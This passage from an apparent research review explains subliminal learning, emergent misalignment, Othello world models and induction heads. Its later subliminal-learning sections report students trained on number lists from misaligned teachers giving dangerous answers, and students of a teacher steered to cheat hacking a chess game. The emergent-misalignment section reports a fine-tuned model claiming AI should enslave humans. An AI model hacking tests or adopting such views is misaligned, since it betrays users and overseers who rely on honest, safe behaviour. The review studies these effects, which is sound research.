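
A later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), makes a stronger case for path integration. It describes several models that form hexagonal grid cells when they have to both encode position efficiently and track movement, although none has reproduced the mechanism that hand-built models of the brain use for path integration. It also reports that efficient coding alone is enough to produce hexagonal patterns, but these point in different directions. When the network also has to track movement,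 the patterns line up, as they do within a group of real grid cells.

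## How can training on unrelated data change what a model does?

A network can acquire traits from another network through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before.

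This is a form of distillation, with the model that favors owls as the teacher and the copy as the student. Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where the mathematics is easier to follow.

### Learning digits from random noise

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora repeated the digit experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, has two hidden layers of 256 units, and produces 13 outputs. Ten of the outputs stand for the digits, and the other three have no assigned meaning.

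The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits from the standard MNIST collection, with a loss that covers only the ten digit outputs. The three spare outputs change anyway because they use the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher but trains on images of pure noise. Its loss compares only its three spare outputs with the teacher's. It never trains on a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs.

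The students classified 55.28% of the test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

### Why the student follows the teacher

Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by $D$ from the shared start. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the copied outputs, a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If $D$ is small, the teacher's copied outputs differ from the student's by about $JD$. With half the squared difference as the loss and a step size of $\eta$, the student's first step is

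$$\Delta = \eta\,J^\top J D$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$D^\top \Delta = \eta\,D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\,\lVert JD\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change overall. This holds for any inputs and any copied outputs.

For example, a network might have two weights and one copied output, $w_1 + 2w_2$, so that $J = (1, 2)$. If training raises the teacher's first weight by 3 and lowers its second by 1, the copied output rises by 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student's weights then rise by 0.1 and 0.2. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two weight changes is still positive, at $0.1 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.1$.

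If the teacher took only one small gradient step on its digit loss, then $D$ points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. Any small step with a positive inner product with $D$ also lowers the loss, so the student gets better at digits. If the two networks had started from different weights, the gap between their copied outputs would reflect that difference as well as what the teacher had learned, and the inner product could have either sign.

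The argument guarantees much less about real training. If $D$ doesn't affect the copied outputs, the inner product is zero and the student learns nothing from them. A real teacher also takes many steps, so its total weight change may not point in a direction that lowers the digit loss at the starting weights. The student's $J$ also changes during training. Even if each step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's, a network with weights partway between the two may still be bad at digits.

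### What happens over many steps

Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout the student's training, one for copying the spare outputs and one for classifying digits. The inner product of the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps on average. Their mean cosine was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with about 270,000 dimensions, one for each of the network's weights, would typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The student's progress on digits thus came from a weak tendency of the two gradients to align, which persisted over roughly 300 steps.

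They then removed this tendency by subtracting the part of the copying gradient that lay along the digit gradient whenever the two were positively aligned. The student still learned to copy the spare outputs equally well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%. Some fall was expected, because the subtraction removes exactly the part of each step that lowers the digit loss to first order. But accuracy this low means that higher-order effects contribute almost nothing in this network.

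A milder remedy, "liminal training", failed. It penalises the student for moving its spare outputs away from their starting values, with a penalty that fades during training. Accuracy fell only to 48.97%, because the student made up most of the lost progress once the penalty weakened.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, follow the effect through to the student's answers. They write the digit outputs as $W_z g$ and the copied outputs as $W_h g$, where $g$ is the shared hidden layer. Suppose the teacher has taken one training step on a digit image $o$, and the student now takes one step on a noise image $u$. The student's digit outputs on $o$ change by about

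$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\,M M^\top\left(-\nabla_z \ell\right), \qquad M = W_z\,K(o,u)\,W_h^\top$$

Here $\eta_T$ is the teacher's step size and $-\nabla_z \ell$ is the change in the digit outputs that would lower the teacher's loss fastest. The matrix $K(o,u)$, called a kernel, measures how much a weight change that alters the hidden layer's response to $u$ also alters its response to $o$. As with $J^\top J$, multiplying a vector by $MM^\top$ can't reverse its direction.

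When the teacher trains for many steps on many images, extra terms appear that can be positive or negative. Li and colleagues treat them as noise that averages out. They don't prove this, but in their experiments individual steps were noisy and their net effect was consistently helpful.

The formula also implies that the effect has to pass through the hidden layer, the only part of the network that the digit outputs and the copied outputs share. Li and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 copied outputs.

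| Student's starting weights | Weights it trained | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | All | 75.16% |
| Same as the teacher's | Hidden layer only | 73.11% |
| Same as the teacher's | Copied outputs only | 8.37% |
| Different | All | 9.52% |

The number of copied outputs limits how many independent directions $MM^\top$ can pass on. Accuracy rose sharply between one and ten outputs and then levelled off, with a maximum of about 83%.

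Noise images worked better than real digits, and an image of one constant shade worked worst or not at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise making the hidden layer's activations vary in every direction, while real images make them vary in only a few. This explanation makes sense for the constant image but is less convincing for real digits, since the test images vary in those same few directions and should overlap strongly with the digits used in training.

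### A steering vector in language models

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied what a language model learns from the number lists. They mostly used Qwen2.5-7B, with Gemma 3 as a second model. They gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it that it loved cats. They then trained a copy of the original model, without the prompt, on 10,000 filtered number lists from the teacher.

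The training used LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that freezes each weight matrix and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin, trainable matrices. Their width, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. In Qwen, the share of answers naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 2.0% to 67.7%, averaged over six seeds.

Blank and colleagues compared two directions in the residual stream. The teacher vector is the average shift that the cat prompt causes in the original model's activity. The student vector is the average shift that fine-tuning causes without the cat prompt. During training, the student vector increasingly aligned with the teacher vector. In a control student, trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

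Blank and colleagues tested whether these vectors cause the preference by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the teacher vector while the prompted teacher wrote its lists, the new student acquired almost no preference. When they steered the teacher with the vector instead of prompting it, the student did acquire the preference. Adding the student vector to the original model produced the preference without any fine-tuning, and resetting the trained student's activity along that vector to its original value removed over half of the preference. A single vector therefore accounts for much of the effect, though they acknowledge that it doesn't account for all of it.

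They also found a reason for the student to learn the teacher vector. Adding it to the original model lowered the loss on the teacher's number lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the cat prompt itself. So the vector is unrelated to the task only in that the loss formula doesn't include it. It helps predict numbers from a model with a cat prompt, and it also happens to change answers about animals.

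This account also predicts which traits will pass to a student. Across 16 animals, students tended to pick up a preference for those whose vectors could steer the original model's preference, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for four animals had no steering effect, and none of those preferences transferred. In a further experiment, students also learned random vectors from steered teachers, but acquired no recognisable trait.

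### The optimiser and the shared model

In experiments by Blank and colleagues, students acquired the preference when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even at a similar loss. The gradient has a small, consistent component along the teacher vector. With plain gradient descent, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate each step and overwhelm this component. Adam prevents this by scaling each weight's step separately. The preference also transferred when the team froze the tenth of the weights with the smallest Adam scaling factors and gave the rest a common scale instead of separate ones.

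Adam isn't strictly necessary, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred preferences in a Pythia model with 160 million weights using plain gradient descent and a much higher learning rate. They also transferred preferences without LoRA, which counts against the title claim of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In that paper, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared in their models when they trained all the weights.

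Nief and colleagues still found that the effect can be fragile. A love of cats transferred to Qwen best at a LoRA rank of 8, and a love of eagles at 64, with higher or lower ranks working less well. The preference also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained with Qwen's default prompt on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. It named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the same prompt but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Switching off the LoRA weights at just the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

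Blank and colleagues found that the preference didn't transfer between different models. A Qwen student trained on lists from an OLMo (an open model from another developer) that preferred cats chose the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Qwen models of other sizes didn't acquire the preference from the 7-billion-weight teacher either. They suggest that a cat vector has some effects tied to its meaning, which filtering the lists removes, and others specific to one model, which don't pass the preference to a model with different internal directions.

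Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer by running far more combinations. For each condition, they counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. The figures for Pythia models of the same size show how much the shared starting point matters.

| Teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
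| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the smallest of these counts was far above chance, and Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo. A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential to it. The first-order argument doesn't rule out transfer between models that start differently, because it doesn't apply to them.

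### Where a single vector falls short

Adding the same vector to every input can't make a network distinguish one digit from another. Blank and colleagues checked this by training only the digit classifier's biases, the constants added at each layer, to copy the teacher's spare outputs. Accuracy stayed close to 10%. They conclude that their account applies to language models but doesn't explain the digit classifier.

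It may not apply to all language models. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested a small Gemma model and Llama 3.1. Students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, although they acquired the animal preference just as strongly. The disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come partly from the choice of vector, since Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the teacher's actual prompt. But that choice can't explain why, when Hadley and Gultepe trained a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' lists with the rest of the model frozen, it didn't reliably produce the preference.

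Hadley and Gultepe think that accidental connections in the weights link animals to numbers. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. If the trait passed through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a trait, though it doesn't show that they are the main way traits transfer in a model without added noise.

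More complicated traits are harder for the single-vector account to explain. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a function that no training text could contain. This took 50,000 examples. The teacher then answered general instructions and continued lists of words, and the team removed all digits and task-related words from this material. After training on it, a student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for the best linear formula.

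The student learned this only when it was trained to copy the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. When it trained on the teacher's text alone, it learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were useless. The probabilities include how the teacher ranked the tokens it didn't choose, so they give the student far more information at each position than the text alone does.

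Dubiński and colleagues then optimised a steering vector for the task itself. On ordinary test inputs, it did as well as the student, explaining 39% of the variation. On inputs outside the training range, it explained only 11%, while the student still explained 29%. They found a similar gap in letter counting. Training a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best vector raised it only to 48.8%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on numbers, did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names.

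### Which tokens carry the trait?

Other explanations focus on which tokens in the training data transmit a trait. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues trace the transmission to the output layer. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions in its residual stream, so the output directions of different tokens can't all be perpendicular. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also slightly raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, including "087". A teacher with a preference for owls would produce "087" a little too often, and a student that learned to do the same would raise the probability of "owl".

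Zur and colleagues found that such entangled numbers were more common in the lists for most of the animals. The link also worked without training. When they told Qwen that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. But when they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from using unlikely tokens, the student still chose the owl about 28% of the time, down from 60%, so entanglement through rare tokens is probably only part of the explanation.

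Schrodi and colleagues later removed the entangled tokens from the data and found that the trait still passed to the student. They point instead to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that masking these positions in the loss mostly removes the transfer. This identifies which part of the data matters, but it doesn't explain how predicting those numbers changes an answer about animals. The steering vector offers one explanation for that, so the two accounts are compatible.

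Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of lists with a random one, preserving only how often the biased teacher used each number. Training on these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In Pythia, then, much of the signal can come from how often each number appears rather than from the order of the numbers.

Entanglement may matter more when the student is trained to copy the teacher's probabilities. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves the trait's own token out of the loss for this kind of training and examines which other tokens the student comes to favour. They tend to be those closest to the excluded token in the output layer, with a correlation of 0.44. When the excluded token is "owl", they include "eagle", so part of this channel has a meaning that a person could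 recognise.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* proposes a more general mechanism, in which many weak correlations between training examples and a trait add up to a large change in behaviour. Its method, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it, scores existing examples by how well they agree with a prompted model and keeps the best matches, so no teacher has to write anything. Tang and colleagues note that preferences can pass between model families this way, presumably because the families share more associations for ordinary text than for numbers.

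### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

A model can also pick up harmful behaviour from training on numbers. Cloud and colleagues trained students on number lists from misaligned teachers, which were models that gave malicious answers. According to Scientific American, the students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the team filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where hacking the game was the only way to win. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

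Training on data that is visibly harmful in one narrow way can also make a model broadly misaligned. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this effect in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

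In one control experiment, fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned, so the cause was not fine-tuning on code in general. In another, the model was fine-tuned on examples where the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but writing it was no longer malicious, and the model did not become misaligned. The model in the original experiment seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give users dangerous code. Lecture notes from MIT similarly suggest that fine-tuning may move a model in a general "malicious" direction, which affects many other kinds of output.

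The model could in principle have learned to write insecure code and changed nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigated why this doesn't happen by default. They got models to learn a narrow solution by penalising changes in their behaviour on other subjects, then compared it with the broad solution that ordinary fine-tuning produces. The broad solution reached a lower loss for a change of the same size and held up better when disturbed. It also affected the models' predictions of ordinary text more, which suggests that pre-training had already made this direction of change important.

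This fits how gradient descent works, since it favours changes that lower the loss a lot for a small movement in the weights. Making harmful answers more likely on every subject may take little more than a push along one existing direction, while limiting the change to code also requires the model to detect the subject. Fine-tuning on code alone doesn't train the model to do this, because its answers to other questions don't affect the loss.

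## Do predictors model the world behind their data?

A board game is a harder test than the artificial sources in the belief-state experiments, which had only a few hidden states each. The network is given only lists of moves, not the board, but the position on the board determines which moves can come next. If the network represents this position internally and uses it to predict moves, it has a world model.

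Most of the evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and a disc's colour can depend on every move since it was placed.

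### Reading the board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The team gave the network no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

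The team then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20.4% of squares, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the network's activity by gradient descent until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that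 had learned only which moves tend to follow which others would not be expected to predict the right moves on an impossible board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

A probe with a hidden layer can do some calculation itself, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the network, might have worked out the board. This is less likely because the probe failed on untrained networks, but the probe could still have finished a calculation the network had only begun.

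Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by training linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white.

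The difference comes from whose turn it is. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $s$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour, with black as +1, is then

$$b = s\,m$$

A linear probe can add $s$ and $m$ but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour from a network that encodes only ownership and turn. Ownership is also the more useful feature, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

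The linear code made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer instead of running gradient descent. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left only 0.02 errors per position.

Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. A person following a game would update the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't do 60 updates one after another. It has to combine the moves in parallel, and some attention heads seem to help by attending only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. The researchers did not work out the whole calculation.

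High accuracy can mislead if much of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a simplified board on which no disc ever changes colour, which anyone could fill in from the record of who played where. The linear "mine/yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between this simplified board's accuracy and a perfect score. Most of the probe's information about colour changes must therefore come from the network's activity rather than from that record.

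### Seven more models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, the versions without earlier language training made errors in 2.8% to 5.5% of cases. Earlier training on language sometimes made the models worse at Othello.

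Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would turn one model's final-layer activity into another's, instead of using probes. After mapping, the activity of different models on random games had a cosine similarity of 73% to 97%, even when the method had no matched examples to learn from. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

The low error rates extend the original result to other architectures, but the similarity scores seem to add little evidence that the networks represent the board. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games these models still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so they did not share an accurate representation of which moves are legal. Two networks could also score as similar because both record which squares are occupied, which doesn't require representing how discs change colour.

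### Different boards with the same legal moves

A predictor can nearly always name a legal move without tracking the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns rarely fill up until the very end.

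They therefore test whole continuations. In the compression test, two different lists of moves lead to the same position, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the lists lead to different positions, and the network should pick out the continuations that are legal in one position but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of true distinctions that it makes.

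They tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on about 110,000 championship games. They also trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan that followed either the shortest routes or random walks.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
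| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The Othello network that most claims about world models are based on passed the test almost perfectly. The network trained on championship games failed, although nonlinear probes could read the board from it with about 90% accuracy.

The compression score of zero probably exaggerates the failure. The test counts a move as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so the network fails if a single move falls just below this level after only one of the two lists. A network trained on human games can also predict better by treating the lists differently, because how players reached a position is evidence of how they will continue.

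This doesn't explain the network's failures when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. With 1% of moves replaced, the share of games it completed legally fell from 100% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 5%. The network trained on random games stayed at 97% or above. Its training data contained far more games, and more varied ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference helped.

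In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked instead what a trained network carries over to new tasks. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled examples, and checked how the networks then labelled other lists of moves. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and unrelated labels to lists that lead to different boards.

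Prediction training did not help a transformer treat identical boards alike or tell different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score for treating the same board alike was about 0.70 with or without that training, and its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained network scored only 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks generalise by the set of legal next moves rather than by the board itself.

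Other results in the same paper complicate this. Prediction training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when it was fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs on the board. That task needs the colour of every disc, including those with no bearing on the next move, so the network must have had much of this information available. The random labels may also poorly match how the network stores the board. If each square has its own direction, boards that differ in only one or two squares will have similar representations, and fine-tuning on a few examples will tend to give them the same label. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike than average, which would lower the score further.

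### A board or a collection of rules?

Alternatively, the Othello network may contain many local rules of thumb instead of one coherent model of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron, found by earlier researchers, that responds when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. The rule doesn't check the colours of those discs, so on its own it would sometimes be wrong.

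To see how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicted its neuron's activity from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs that had just changed colour. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal.

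The team then chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that responded to the first. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of cases when only the first pattern was present, and in 9.4% when only the second was. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe. But the probability usually did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways to recognise the move.

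Most of these rules take the state of particular squares as input, so they still depend on a representation of the board. Trees worked about as well with the board state that probes read from the network as with the true board. The early layers seem to compute the board state, partly through crude rules like the one for A4, and layers 5 and 6 then seem to check it for patterns that make moves legal. The evidence counts against the network having a single general procedure for applying the rules of Othello. A collection of local rules can be very accurate on typical boards and still fail on unusual ones.

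### Squares that don't affect the next move

Suppose one row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square and trap both white discs. If the white disc next to the black one were black instead, the move would still be legal, because it would trap the other white disc. As long as no other line is affected, the colour of that disc makes no difference to the legal moves now, though it may matter a great deal a few moves later.

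Rofin and colleagues used their division of the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts to study how a network learns about such discs. They trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games and counted a disc as useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal next moves, and as useless otherwise. In every layer, probes read useful discs more accurately than useless ones, and the gap widened in the layers closer to the output.

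The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient moved the representation towards its final form over all of training.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

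Useless squares got no detectable direct signal, but they got a small pre-cached signal from later moves and a larger shared one. Their total signal was clearly above zero but well below that of useful squares. Both sides in the dispute were therefore partly right. Probes can recover the whole board better than chance, and networks confuse boards with the same legal moves because they have weaker representations of the squares where those boards differ.

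The explanation fits the evidence, but it is based on one network trained from one random seed, and on only 16 squares in the middle of the board. It also concerns random games, so it doesn't explain why the network trained on championship games did so much worse.

### Planets without Newton

Othello has one obvious latent state, but physical data may allow several equally correct descriptions. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets in orbit and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of their positions. Its predictions were excellent, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

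$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them.

For our own solar system, the network received 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, a program searched for formulas to describe the forces the network predicted in five samples of solar systems. It found a different nonsensical formula for each sample. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

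The larger test was not entirely fair, because a planet's mass had no effect on its path in these simulations, so the network could predict the path without inferring the mass. But this can't fully explain the network's failure, because Vafa and colleagues made the masses irrelevant in the test on our solar system by scaling the forces separately for each orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

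*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network began with no information about which bins were next to each other and never fully learned it. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, which makes it hard to calculate distances accurately.

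Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on coordinates as plain numbers, with noise added to keep small errors from building up. The networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they could read. When they could read only the last two, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9).

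A planet's orbit is an ellipse, as Kepler found before Newton explained it, so the second kind of network also captured something true about the data. It made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many noisy points is more reliable than a force calculated from two. Newton's force law also covers paths that are not ellipses, but that does not reduce the prediction loss on elliptical orbits, so training did not favor his description. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the networks to check which of these quantities the predictions depend on.

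### Contacts in proteins

The same question applies to protein language models, which learn from natural data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Two amino acids far apart on the chain may touch once it folds, which biologists call a contact. When one of them changes during evolution, the other often changes to compensate. A network trained to fill in hidden amino acids can therefore predict better if it learns which pairs change together, and researchers can check those pairs against structures measured in the laboratory.

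Rao, Meier and colleagues showed in 2020 that a simple classifier, fitted on only 20 proteins of known structure, could read contacts from the attention weights of such a network. The best network did better than a leading statistical method that compares related proteins. In 2024, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues studied how a later network, ESM-2, finds contacts. It recovered them best from short stretches of the chain around the two partners, which suggests that it stores pairs of short patterns that tend to occur together. Contacts are real features of the folded protein, but a network can learn them this way without modelling how the chain folds.

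### What each kind of evidence establishes

If a probe's results clearly beat both those from an untrained network and an easy guess, they show that the information is present in a form simple enough for the probe to read. A failed probe shows much less. Linear probes for black and white did poorly on a network with a nearly perfect linear code for the board, because the probes were trained on the wrong variable. Similarly, a researcher who looked only for forces in the networks with long memories would have missed the ellipses.

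A successful intervention also shows that the network's predictions depend on the representation, at least in the positions tested, but the network may have other methods too. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can first be read. Few squares are empty by then, so simpler clues may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions correctly in these late positions, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network apparently uses both the board representation and one or more shortcuts.

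A network that fails to generalise didn't apply the right structure to that task after that amount of further training. It may still contain the information, as the experiment with counting discs suggests. But the failure matters more than a good probe result to anyone who wants to rely on the network in unfamiliar conditions. A linear probe could read the current intersection with 91% accuracy from the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes, and the network gave valid directions for 99% of trips. When Vafa and colleagues forced it off its chosen route at 10% of turns, always onto the legal street it had rated least likely, it reached the destination by a valid route only 6% of the time.

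## Do predictors acquire learning procedures, plans or aims of their own?

Prediction training can teach a network about one game, such as how to represent an Othello board, but it can also give a network more general procedures, including a way of learning. A language model often does a new task better after reading a few examples in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. Researchers can explain part of this in-context learning. They have also found networks that prepare for a word or a chess move several steps ahead. There is much less evidence on whether any of these networks has an aim of its own.

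### How an induction head copies

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, illustrates it with a transformer that has to continue the sequence A B C A B. In the first layer, one head attends from each token to the one before it and records that earlier token in the residual stream.

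| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 5 the current token is B, so the head attends to any position with a record of B. Only position 3 matches, so the head copies the token there, C, which raises the probability of C.

The head needs the first layer's records. Without them it could match the earlier B at position 2, but the vector there would not contain the fact that C came next, because a transformer's vectors contain nothing about later tokens. The same procedure works for any tokens, even pairs that never appeared together in training.

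### A sudden change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how this mechanism forms in 34 transformers. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there in models of many sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump. These changes didn't occur in one-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence.

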